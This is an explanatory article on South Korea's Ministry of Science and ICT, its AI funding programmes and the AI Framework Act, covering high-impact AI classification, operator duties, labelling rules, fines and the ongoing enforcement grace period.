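# South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT and the AI Framework Act

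## The ministry and how the Act was made

The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) is the South Korean government department in charge of scientific research, telecommunications and artificial intelligence. It pays for a large part of the country's AI development. Since 22 January 2026 it has also administered the AI Framework Act, sometimes translated as the AI Basic Act. The Act sets duties for "AI business operators", meaning companies that develop AI and provide it, or that offer products or services using AI. The National Assembly, the country's single-chamber parliament, passed the Act in December 2024, half a year after the European Union adopted its own AI law.

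The ministry took its present name in July 2017, when President Moon Jae-in's new government reorganised the Ministry of Science, ICT and Future Planning, which was created in 2013. It allocates radio spectrum, oversees telephone and internet companies, and distributes funding for the main state research programmes. The total state research budget for 2027 is 39.4 trillion won (about $29 billion), 11% more than in 2026 (정, 2026, *내년 정부 연구개발(R&D) 예산, 39조4000억 확정*).

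Yoo Sang-im was minister when the Act passed. Bae Kyung-hoon, who had headed LG AI Research, the LG conglomerate's AI laboratory, took over in July 2025, and a government reorganisation that October made the science minister a deputy prime minister. Bae has used the rank mostly to promote AI. At a press conference marking a year in office, he announced a new state-sponsored AI model for cybersecurity (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*).

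Four bodies outside the ministry's offices do much of the daily work. The National Information Society Agency (NIA) runs data and computing programmes. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA) writes technical standards and certifies products. The Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) does engineering research and houses the Korea AI Safety Institute. The Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI) supplies policy research.

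### Voluntary rules, 2019 to 2023

Before the Act, the ministry offered AI companies only advice on their conduct. The government's National Strategy for AI of December 2019 was mainly a plan for growth, with a forecast of up to 455 trillion won in economic benefits by 2030. It adopted an "allow first, regulate later" approach, under which companies could release new AI products without asking permission and the state would step in if harm appeared. The phrase later caused trouble when it appeared in a draft law.

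In December 2020 the ministry and KISDI issued voluntary ethics guidelines. They set out three principles (human dignity, the common good, and the use of technology for its proper purpose) and ten requirements, including privacy, safety and transparency.

The same month, the Seoul start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Within weeks it was producing slurs against lesbians and disabled people. Users also discovered that Scatter Lab had trained it on private messages customers had uploaded to the company's relationship-advice apps. Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021, and in April the Personal Information Protection Commission, the country's privacy regulator, imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, then a little over $90,000. The commission could act because a privacy statute already existed, but only the guidelines covered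 the slurs, which had caused at least as much of the outcry.

The Digital Bill of Rights, which President Yoon Suk Yeol's government published in September 2023, did not close this gap. Its 28 articles cover matters such as access to digital services and people's control over their own data, but it is a declaration of principle and carries no penalties.

### Models and chips

The ministry has far more resources as a promoter of AI. Its 2027 budget proposal allocated 9.4 trillion won to AI, 84% more than in 2026 and 57% of the government's planned AI spending (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*).

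The best-known programme is a contest to build a Korean foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many products can be built on. It began in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. The ministry lends processors to the competing teams and eliminates some teams at each stage. It started with five teams and dropped those of Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. It then admitted a start-up, Motif Technologies, to fill a vacant place, but dropped it in August. That left LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*).

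Motif filed an objection to its elimination. Its model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used benchmark of AI performance; *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) gives the other scores as 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. But the index was worth only 25 points out of 100. A test by NIA was worth another 15, expert reviews up to 35 and user reviews up to 25. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said that the margins were very small and that a different team had come top in each category, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026). Ryu attributed Motif's defeat to usability and declined to give the detailed scores, saying they might harm the company. The ministry may well have been right that a capable model does little for industry if few people can use it, but outsiders cannot check its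 assessment of Motif without those scores. Each remaining team was awarded the use of about 1,000 Nvidia B200 processors for half a year, worth some 40 billion won.

By the autumn the ministry was doubting its own design. Bae had said in August that the evaluation system was behind global standards. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) described a review of whether to hold the last round. Officials traced the change to April 2026, when the US company Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model and the gap with the leaders suddenly looked much wider. Han Dong-hoon, an independent lawmaker, disagreed, arguing that American and Chinese models had also been advancing in 2025. "What was lacking was our strategy," he said.

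In October the ministry responded by keeping the contest and adding a second, much larger programme for a "frontier" model, one near the top of the world rankings. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, the state would invest 4.7 trillion won in exchange for shares. About 3.9 trillion would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips used to train AI models), and 800 billion would go on training data. Private investors would have to match the state's investment. Even so, Ryu said at a press conference on 2 October that it was unrealistic to aim for parity with the richest American companies, and named China's best open models as the target, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*.

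With this much money going to a frontier model, the purpose of the older contest is hard to explain. Kyoungjin Choi, a law professor at Gachon University, points out in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) that the contest also began as an attempt to build a frontier model. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expected companies and public bodies to switch to the frontier model as soon as one existed. Bae replied that factories and government offices often need something cheaper, faster or more specialised than the largest model. That is true, but meeting those needs is a more modest goal than the 2025 target of 95%.

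The contest should produce two finalists in February 2027, and the ministry expects to choose the recipients of the frontier money at about the same time, after a call for applicants that was to open once the 2027 budget passed, according to *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026). The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December 2026. It cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's overall plan and added 10.3 trillion elsewhere, according to *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (박, 2026). The sums above are from the government's proposal, before these changes.

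Eom Yeol, the head of the ministry's AI policy office, said in November that support for the contest's teams would continue after the third stage. In the same speech (안, 2026, *엄열 과기정통부 실장 "AI 선도국 따라잡을 마지막 골든타임"*), he compared each country's best model on the Artificial Analysis index: 63 for the United States, 60 for China and 47 for South Korea. Motif's model also had a score of 47 when the ministry eliminated it.

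All this makes the ministry an awkward regulator. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are AI business operators, so the ministry that lends them processors can also inspect and fine them, and its minister used to run one of the three. If the frontier programme goes ahead as planned, the state will own shares in a company that has duties under the Act, and strict enforcement could lower the value of those shares. In the nuclear field, South Korea decided that one ministry should not both promote an industry and regulate it. The science ministry funded nuclear research and regulated nuclear safety until October 2011, when the government moved safety to a separate commission, seven months after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

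Keeping the two jobs together has some merit. Officials who fund a model learn things about it that an outside inspector might not, and they can use funding to reward caution. The ministry rated LG's model highly for reliability and risk management, for example. Other authorities can also act, as the Scatter Lab case showed. But funding gives the ministry leverage only over companies that want the state's help, and only if it is prepared to see a national favourite fail.

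### The path through the National Assembly

Lawmakers had been arguing over how to balance promoting AI with controlling it since July 2020, when the first AI bill reached the Assembly. More bills followed, and in February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven into a single draft. The draft made "allow first, regulate later" a legal principle. Anyone would be able to develop and release AI, and the state could restrict it only where it threatened people's life, safety or rights, or seriously endangered public order and welfare.

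Supporters believed this gave certainty to start-ups, which could not wait for permits. Civic groups and the National Human Rights Commission wanted the clause removed because the public would bear the harm before the state could act. The state can only "regulate later" if someone notices the harm, so their objection is strongest for AI in hiring or lending, where a rejected applicant may never learn that software had a part in the decision.

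The quarrel stalled the draft, and so did a dispute over control of the public broadcasters. The committee responsible for science also handles broadcasting, and the parties spent much of the term on that dispute. The draft lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

Members of the new Assembly submitted 19 AI bills, which the science committee combined into one and approved unanimously on 26 November 2024, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The combined bill no longer included "allow first, regulate later". Unlike the EU's law, the Act does not ban any use of AI outright.

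A week after the committee vote, on the night of 3 December, President Yoon declared martial law. Lawmakers voted it down within hours and impeached Yoon on 14 December. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee nevertheless approved the AI bill on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The next day, the Assembly impeached the acting president.

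The Act met little opposition, even though the parties agreed on almost nothing else that month, partly because both wanted a strong AI industry. It probably also helped that the Act left many of the hardest choices for later, so lawmakers could vote for regulation in principle without voting on most of the burdens it would impose. Choi noted in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that lower-level rules would have to settle the types and scope of high-impact AI, the category of uses that may significantly affect people's life, safety or basic rights. The ministry had to draft those rules, above all the presidential decree known as the Enforcement Decree.

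The ministry presented the Act's passage chiefly as an industrial success. Its statement on the day of the vote quoted Yoo on national competitiveness and the private investment that legal certainty would bring. Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* listed Yoo's next steps as the lower-level rules, more support for industry and a national computing centre. The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and gave companies a year to prepare.

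### What the Act contains, and who decides

As passed, the Act has 43 articles in six chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General provisions | 1–5 | Purpose, definitions, scope |
| 2. Governance | 6–12 | Three-year national plan, presidential committee, policy centre, safety institute |
| 3. Development and industry | 13–26 | Research, standards, training data, small companies, industrial clusters, data centres |
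| 4. Ethics and trustworthiness | 27–36 | Voluntary ethics and certification (27–30); duties of AI business operators (31–36) |
| 5. Supplementary provisions | 37–41 | Funding, delegation of tasks, inspections |
| 6. Penalties | 42–43 | Criminal penalties and administrative fines |

The chapter on industry takes up 14 articles, about a third of the Act, while the duties of AI business operators take up six. Counting articles is a crude measure, since one line about risk management can cost a company more than it gains from ten lines about clusters, and many of the promotional articles allow the government to give help but don't require it. Still, the proportions fit the order in which the ministry presents the law.

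The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually argues for light regulation, sees the combination itself as the risk. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* argues that strategy, promotion and regulation depend on one another in any country, but that a single statute ties them so closely that a mistake in one damages the rest. ITIF approves of the strategy and most of the promotion, but thinks the regulation is blunt. It also objects to Article 17, which gives small and medium-sized companies priority for support, arguing that advanced AI requires scale. The ministry's practice has already moved towards ITIF's view on that point. The frontier programme is meant to concentrate money instead of spreading it, although Ryu has promised start-ups a fair chance to apply.

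The National AI Strategy Committee, chaired by the president, sits above the ministry. Yoon's government created it in 2024 as the National AI Committee, the Act gave it a statutory basis, and President Lee Jae-myung's government enlarged and renamed it in September 2025. The ministry draws up a national AI plan every three years, and the committee approves it. The committee also decides on research strategy and investment across all ministries, and its eight subcommittees help to align the ministries' AI budgets. ITIF put those budgets at 10.1 trillion won for 2026, three times the figure for 2025.

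The committee also influences regulation. Under Article 8 it can recommend that a ministry change a law or a system, and the ministry must then draw up a plan to do so. ITIF argues that this makes the committee a "de facto master regulator" with too little knowledge of medicine, finance or transport, and would prefer to leave the rules to the ministries that know those fields. That seems to overstate the committee's power, since a duty to draw up a plan is weaker than an order, and the powers to inspect and fine belong to the science minister. Still, few ministries will ignore a recommendation from a body under the president.

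In practice the committee depends on the ministry for much of what it decides. The committee's first meeting after its change of name had four items on the agenda. The committee had prepared two of them, the national action plan and its own operating rules. The other two, a roadmap for a national AI computing centre and draft guidelines for the Act's Enforcement Decree, came from the ministries, and the Ministry of Science and ICT was responsible for both the computing centre and the decree. The committee can overrule the ministry, but it is a poor check on a ministry that promotes AI too eagerly, because the committee's chair has made it a national goal to become one of the world's top three AI powers.

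## Who the Act binds and what counts as high-impact AI

The Act's duties fall on AI business operators. Under Article 2, these can be companies, associations, individuals or state bodies, and there are two kinds. A developer makes AI and provides it to others. A provider uses a developer's AI to offer a product or service. *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Shin & Kim, gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of developers and Wrtn Technologies, which offers a writing service based on a foundation model, as an example of a provider.

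Article 2 also defines two groups who have no duties. A user is anyone who receives an AI product or service. For example, a film-maker who generates clips with OpenAI's video model Sora is a user, not an operator. An affected person is someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights an AI product or service significantly affects, whether or not they use it.

The Ministry of Science and ICT's *인공지능 영향평가 가이드라인* (Guideline on AI Impact Assessment, 2026) illustrates all four roles with software that marks pupils' foreign-language essays. The company behind the underlying model is the developer, the company that sells the marking software is the provider, the school or teacher is the user, and the pupil is the affected person. The provider must tell the school in advance that the product runs on AI, and must have a plan to protect users. It owes the pupil much less, because the articles on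 notice and protection refer to users. Under one of the basic principles in Article 3, however, affected persons should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as is technically and reasonably possible. The Act gives the school, as a user, no duties to the pupil, although the EU's law would give it some.

While the Enforcement Decree was still a draft, CCIA (2025), a trade association of technology companies, complained that the term "AI business operator" was too broad. It wanted separate duties for companies that build AI and companies that put it into services, and a definition of "user" that covered only the final recipient. According to MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025), the ministry listed the definition of AI businesses and the duties of each type among five issues that had drawn significant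 comment.

Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) records that the president signed the Decree on 21 January 2026, a day before it took effect. Under Article 27, if a developer has already taken measures on risk management, explanation and user protection, those measures count as the provider's own unless the provider makes a major change to how the system functions.

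A lot therefore depends on what counts as a major change. The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, lists factors such as performance, safety, purpose and context of use, and includes a test of whether the result is still essentially the same AI. It treats a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as a developer, because the company has changed the model's purpose. This is hard to reconcile with the essay-marking example, in which the ministry calls a company that builds on a foundation model a provider. The stricter reading, which makes the company a developer, seems better because the maker of a general-purpose model can't know that someone will use it to mark essays and is unlikely to have taken any measures with pupils in mind.

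### Foreign companies, defence and security

The Act also applies to AI systems abroad if they affect users or markets in South Korea, as the US law firm Cooley notes. It does not apply to AI that serves only defence or national security, in cases that the Decree specifies. The Act would therefore still cover a face-recognition system that both the army and the police use.

A foreign operator with no address or business office in the country must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three thresholds:

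- total revenue of 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (roughly $7 million) in the previous year;
- an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

The requirement may also apply to a company that the ministry has fined for ignoring a suspension or correction order, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters. The representative submits safety reports on very large models, asks the ministry to confirm whether an AI system is high-impact, and helps the operator carry out its duties.

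ITIF wants to drop the revenue and user thresholds that determine which foreign companies must appoint a domestic representative, and to apply stricter oversight only to high-impact AI, whether the company is foreign or Korean. Size is a poor measure of risk. A foreign company that earns 5 billion won a year from hiring software may need no representative, while a huge foreign manufacturer with a trivial chatbot would need one. But exempting Korean companies is hardly favouritism, because the representative is mainly a point of contact and a Korean company already has an address to which the ministry can send an order.

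### The two-part test

AI is high-impact if it is used in one of the areas that Article 2 lists and could significantly affect or endanger people's life, physical safety or basic rights. A program that corrects the spelling in job advertisements, for example, is used in hiring but would not qualify, because it hardly threatens anyone's rights.

CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the full wording of the areas. In brief, they are:

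- energy supply;
- production of drinking water;
- systems for providing and using health care;
- medical devices, including digital ones;
- nuclear materials and facilities;
- biometric information in criminal investigations and arrests;
- judgements or evaluations with a significant impact on an individual's rights and obligations, such as those in hiring and lending;
- the main operations of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems;
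- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service or what they must pay;
- assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school.

The Decree can add further areas, but the ministry's guideline on duties lists only these ten. University marking is not among them.

The Act does not define a "significant" effect. Under the draft Decree, the ministry had to weigh the impact, severity and frequency of the risk, along with the particular features of each area. The ministry's draft guidelines of 2025 were a little more specific, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025). Their criteria were how essential the right at stake is and how far the AI raises the risk to it, along with a balanced view that includes the system's positive effects and its social acceptability. The last two are odd things to weigh in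 a test of risk, because a loan-screening system may approve more people overall and still unfairly reject some, who gain nothing from the other approvals. The ministry issued its final guideline on 22 January 2026 and revised it a week later, as Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT adopted guideline on standards and examples* (2026) records.

### From the company's own review to the impact assessment

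| Step | Article | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Review whether the AI is high-impact before offering it | 33 | Binding |
| Ask the ministry to confirm | 33 | Optional |
| Tell users in advance that the product runs on high-impact AI | 31 | Binding |
| Manage risk, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight, keep records | 34 | Binding |
| Follow the ministry's detailed notice on these measures | 34 | Recommended |
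| Assess the impact on basic rights | 35 | The company must "endeavour" to do so |

A company first reviews for itself whether its AI is high-impact. If it is unsure, it can send the ministry a description of the product, an outline of the training data and evidence of how the system works in use. Under the draft Decree's timetable, which the ministry's guideline on impact assessment reproduces, the ministry has 30 days to reply and can extend this once, by up to 30 days, if it gives its reasons in writing. A company that disagrees with the reply has 10 days to request a second review, and the ministry must then consult an expert committee and reply within another 30 days. The process can take up to 100 days, which is a long time for a start-up waiting to launch, but no company has to ask. A company that already considers its AI high-impact can go straight to meeting the duties.

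Only operators can request a ruling. A job applicant who suspects that a company has wrongly classified its own software as not high-impact can at most file a complaint that might prompt an investigation, and the ministry is deferring most investigations during the grace period.

Five main duties follow if the AI is high-impact. The ministry's guideline on duties explains how much each requires:

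- *Risk management.* The operator needs a policy and people responsible for it, throughout the system's life. Existing staff can do the job, though the ministry recommends keeping them independent of the development team.
- *Explanation.* The operator must be able to explain the result, the main criteria behind it and the training data in outline, as far as is technically possible. Results that seriously affect users' rights need more detail than minor ones.
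- *User protection.* Users must have a way to object to a decision or ask for an explanation. A human expert might then re-examine the decision, or staff might explain it from the system's logs.
- *Human oversight.* Nobody has to watch the system around the clock, but someone must have the authority to step in at once when it goes wrong.
- *Records.* The operator must document these measures and keep the documents for five years.

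The Decree also requires operators to publish the main points of their plans, except for trade secrets, online or at their premises. They must include the name and contact details of the person who oversees the AI. These details may be the most useful item for an affected person, since anyone can read them.

A provider that relies on a developer's measures still has to arrange its own oversight and keep its own records. It can ask the developer for the documents it needs, but the developer only has to try to cooperate. A small Korean company buying from a large foreign developer may have little leverage if the developer doesn't provide them.

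The impact assessment comes before launch. Under the draft Decree, the operator identifies who could be affected and which basic rights are at stake, describes the likely social and economic effects, and plans how to prevent or repair harm. It can do this itself or hire someone else. Public bodies must give priority consideration to products that have been assessed, so companies that sell to the government have much more reason to do an assessment than those that sell only to banks or private employers. Yet this is the step that deals most directly with affected persons. In the essay-marking example, the ministry wants the assessment to concentrate on the pupil's rights.

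### Hard cases

The Act mentions loan screening by name, but a bank that screens applicants with AI it built itself could argue that it is neither a developer nor a provider under the Act. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, explained the argument at a seminar on 16 November 2026, as 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. The bank could say that it is not a developer because it provides its customers with loans and provides the AI to no one, and that it is not a provider because no developer has provided AI to it. On this reading, nobody has to tell applicants that AI took part in the decision. Kang did not claim that in-house AI is exempt, but said the Act should rule the argument out.

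The ministry partly answers this in its guideline on impact assessment, which treats a company that offers a service based on its own model as both a developer and a provider. But the bank can reply that a loan is not an AI service. The guideline on duties describes an AI service as one that makes AI available for use, and a loan applicant does not use the screening model in any ordinary sense.

The better argument against the bank is that lawmakers who listed loan screening can hardly have meant to leave out banks that write their own software. The bank's reading would also, strangely, leave nobody with duties under the Act when a bank builds its own model, even though a vendor selling it the same model would have them. Financial regulation may fill part of the gap, since the Financial Services Commission has its own AI guidelines, which it updated in June 2026, according to its *FSC Holds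 Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (2026). But amending the Act would be safer than relying on a judge to put its purpose above its wording.

Kang also raised insurance pricing and automated investing, neither of which is on the list. The clause on hiring and lending also covers other judgements that significantly affect an individual's rights and obligations. Insurance pricing seems to fit, because the AI evaluates a person and the result determines what that person pays. Automated investing fits less well, because the AI is judging the market, not the customer. Yet one of the ministry's examples of harm to property rights is an AI that misreads a brief market swing and sells a large amount of someone's assets. Such a system could have a significant effect and still fall outside every listed area. Kang did not want to classify all such services as high-impact, but wanted the law to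 be specific enough for companies to predict whether theirs would be. In the meantime, some companies are considering a "medium-risk" category of their own.

When an AI scores job applicants but a person makes the decision, one has to find out how much the score influenced the result, according to Kang. The influence may be small if a recruiter reads all 40 applications and glances at the scores. But if the software ranks 2,000 people and the recruiter opens only the top 50 files, the software has in effect rejected the other 1,950. The Act refers to "evaluations" as well as "judgments", which suggests that a score can be enough to make an AI high-impact. Human oversight is also one of the duties for high-impact AI, so it would be strange if a company could leave the category just by providing some.

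A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool looks much like the school in the ministry's example. The toolmaker is the operator, the hospital is the user and the patient is the affected person. The toolmaker must tell the hospital about the AI, but the Act does not make the hospital tell the patient. However, under the ministry's guideline on duties, a business that buys a system and merely operates it needs a risk management plan, though it can adopt the developer's. This is consistent with the school example only if the ministry means a business that offers the AI to others. In that case, a hospital has no duties if its radiologists consult the tool, but is a provider if it lets patients check their symptoms with it.

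Under Article 34, equivalent measures that a company takes under other laws count towards its duties. The Decree's list of such measures covers digital medical devices, so at least the makers of these devices should not have to do everything twice.

### Vagueness and redress

The ministry opened a support desk for companies when the Act took effect. By September 2026 the desk had received 461 online enquiries, of which 117, about a quarter, asked whether a system was high-impact (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Only transparency drew more enquiries, with 212. The companies that ask are probably the careful ones, so the count is a poor guide to how many companies have wrongly decided that their systems are not high-impact.

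Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant effect". Seon wants the criteria in the Act itself or in a binding regulation, not in a ministry notice. The ministry's guideline on duties has no legal force, so a company that follows it has no guarantee that a court will agree. Still, a flexible standard has some merit, since a fixed list would soon be out of date.

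The vagueness also helps to explain why civil-society groups and industry both disliked the draft Decree. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* describes civil-society groups calling the regulation "virtually non-existent" while industry warned that it would harm competitiveness. Both criticisms could be right about different companies, because a cautious company may take on duties it does not have while a bolder one may decide that the Act does not bind it.

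Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service said at the November seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with redress and compensation for affected persons. It also does not settle how developers and the companies that run their systems should share liability, for instance when a model works well on delivery but goes wrong after an update. Jeong wanted a clearer link to existing liability law and insurance, and records good enough to reconstruct an accident, but also wanted lawmakers to study the effects of any new rule before adopting it.

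The objection procedure in the ministry's guideline on duties is for users. It helps affected people when they are also the users, as with a consumer app. But when an employer buys hiring software, the employer is the user, so the procedure is of little help to a rejected applicant.

For now the applicant may do better under the privacy statute. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *South Korea Trends and Developments*, describe the rights it gives people to object to significant automated decisions and to ask for an explanation. 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, also cites the provision containing these rights, Article 37-2, as the source of people's right to know about AI decisions. But the rights cover only fully automated decisions. A borrower rejected solely by a bank's in-house AI can use them, but a job applicant probably cannot if a recruiter has looked at the AI's score.

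## Labelling, fines and the revision of the Act

Most companies will encounter the Act through Article 31, on transparency. It covers generative AI (AI that produces text, sound, images, video or similar output), even for harmless uses. At the ministry's support desk, 212 of the 461 enquiries were about this article.

The article imposes three duties:

| Duty | When it applies | What the user must learn |
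|---|---|---|
| Advance notice, 31(1) | The product or service uses high-impact or generative AI | The service runs on AI |
| Labelling, 31(2) | The service produces output with generative AI | AI generated this output |
| Clear disclosure, 31(3) | The output is sound, images or video that people could mistake for reality | The same, in a way the user will clearly recognise |

A company can give the advance notice in its terms of use, on the screen or, for an offline service, on a sign that customers see before they start.

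A company can label AI output in either of two ways. It can use a label that people can see or hear, such as a logo on a picture or a sentence at the start of a recording. Or it can use a machine-readable label, which only software can read, such as metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) or a watermark hidden in the picture. A company that uses a machine-readable label must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output.

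The rules are looser while the output stays inside the service. According to Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), which summarises the ministry's transparency guideline, a chatbot can show a notice at the start or a logo in the chat window, and a game can mark a character as AI in its name. A tool that helps to draft documents needs a notice before use and a logo on its screen, but doesn't have to label each text. Once the user downloads or shares the output, it must carry the label, for instance in a document's header or in code comments.

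A service that draws cartoon characters can label a picture with an on-screen notice while the picture remains within the service. When the user downloads it, the service can either print a logo in the corner or record in the metadata that AI made the picture. If it chooses metadata, it must also display a message such as "AI generated this image" at the time of download. Only the user, who already knows that AI made the picture, sees that message. If the user then posts the picture online, other people see neither a logo nor the message.

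If the same service produces a realistic photograph of a politician accepting a bribe, metadata is not enough. The company must make a disclosure that users will readily notice, taking into account the age and physical abilities of its main users. A realistic fake video needs a label throughout, while an ordinary AI video needs one only at the start. For works of art, the company can show the label at a different time from the work, or use an invisible one, to avoid spoiling the audience's enjoyment.

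### Who has to label

Shin & Kim illustrate the exemptions with software that makes film actors look younger. The software's developer and the company that offers it to studios both have transparency duties. The studio has none because it is a user, and the platform that streams the film has none either. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also exempted services whose use of AI is obvious and AI that a company uses only for its internal work.

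These rules make the labels easy to evade. An advertiser could generate a fake doctor with a tool that labels its output properly, crop out the logo and run the advertisement. The toolmaker has complied, and the advertiser, as a user, has no duties under the Act. Shin & Kim confirm that the Act gives no basis for penalising anyone other than an AI business operator for removing a label. They mention a bill that would instead use the statute on information networks to put a labelling duty on those who publish advertisements.

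A lawyer quoted by 조 would move the labelling duty to the companies that develop AI models, because they have the technical means to add invisible watermarks. A watermark built into the model would also mark the output of every service that uses it, and would be harder to remove than metadata, which a screenshot doesn't keep. But developers don't control the screen that users see, and people who download an open model can often switch off its watermark.

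In July 2026, Ahn Cheol-soo, a lawmaker from the opposition People Power Party, proposed a sensible division of the labelling duty, in which developers would add machine-readable labels and service providers would add labels that people can recognise. His bill would also clear up confusion in the current rules about who must label. According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the ministry said in January that the duty falls on the company that provides the service directly, but Shin & Kim's film example also includes the developer.

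Another July bill, from Kim Woo-young of the ruling Democratic Party, would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction and generating a background, from labelling (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Exempting colour correction is easy to justify, but a generated background can place a real person at a riot they never attended, so an exemption for backgrounds would need an exception for realistic fakes.

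### Fines and the grace period

Under Article 40, the ministry can investigate suspected breaches of the rules on transparency, high-impact AI and very large models. Officials can visit a company and demand documents, and if they find a violation the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by a US think tank, lists three grounds for a fine, each with a maximum of 30 million won (about $21,000):

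- ignoring an order from the ministry;
- failing to give the advance notice about high-impact or generative AI;
- failing to appoint a domestic representative, for foreign companies that need one.

Failing to label is not on the list of breaches that carry a fine. A service that produces unlabelled fakes risks a fine only if the ministry investigates it, orders it to add labels and finds that it has refused. The same is true of a company that sells hiring software without any plan for managing risk. This leniency is justified, since the number of enquiries suggests that many first breaches will be honest mistakes.

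The size of the fine is harder to defend. The Act's maximum is 30 million won, less than a third of the penalties the privacy regulator imposed on Scatter Lab, a small start-up. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, the maximum is 0.003% of revenue. Suspending a popular service could cost such a company far more, so it might find it cheaper to ignore a suspension order and pay the fine.

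The draft Decree also allowed the ministry to skip an investigation when it already has enough evidence, or when someone has complained for an improper purpose. The second ground could discourage useful complaints, because a competitor with a selfish motive may still be right.

For now the ministry is holding back most of these powers. The idea dates from June 2025, when the ministry told the new president's planning team that it might suspend fines for a while. According to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*, the ministry said this would have much the same effect as delaying the provision itself. It later promised a grace period of at least one year. In January 2026 it extended the promise to investigations, which it would open only in exceptional cases such as deaths, human rights violations or serious damage to the country. Because the ministry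 must find a violation before it can issue an order, the grace period suspends nearly all enforcement.

Fines could begin on 22 January 2027 at the earliest. The ministry does not appear to have announced whether it will start imposing them then or extend the grace period. An extension would spare companies from being fined under rules that the ministry is about to change, but it would also reward those that waited over those that spent money on complying. The ministry could reasonably begin by fining only failures to give the advance notice, which is cheap to provide and which few of the proposed changes would affect.

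### The critics and the ministry's replies

At a National Assembly hearing in February 2025, long before the Act took effect, industry representatives complained about the rules on high-impact AI and watermarks and about the ministry's powers of investigation. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that they asked for a grace period of two to three years. Others wanted to suspend the duties. The ministry rejected this in December 2025 and kept the Decree largely as drafted, but promised to enforce it flexibly (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*).

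The grace period suspends only the fines, so a start-up that ignores the duties is still breaking the law, and a large customer or an investor may refuse to deal with it for that reason. To address such worries, the ministry offers confidential advice through its support desk, anonymously if the company wishes, and said in 2025 that it would seek money to help companies pay for certification and impact assessments.

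In October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, asked for 19 changes. It objected that AI used only inside a company is regulated in the same way as AI for outside customers (박, 2026, *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의*). The exception for internal work already answers much of this objection on labelling, so the objection is stronger for high-impact AI. But the lawyer Kang Ji-won worried that one high-impact use, a bank's in-house loan screening, might escape the Act. The definition of an operator is loose enough to support both concerns. A general exemption for in-house AI would be a mistake, because some of it, such as software for choosing among job applicants, mainly affects people outside the company.

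ITIF has a more basic objection to labelling, which it groups with other reporting duties that it says add paperwork without making companies more accountable. This is fair for a notice telling a user that the cartoon they just asked an AI to make is AI-generated. It is much less fair for a label on a realistic fake, because viewers need to know the content is fake and may have no other way to find out.

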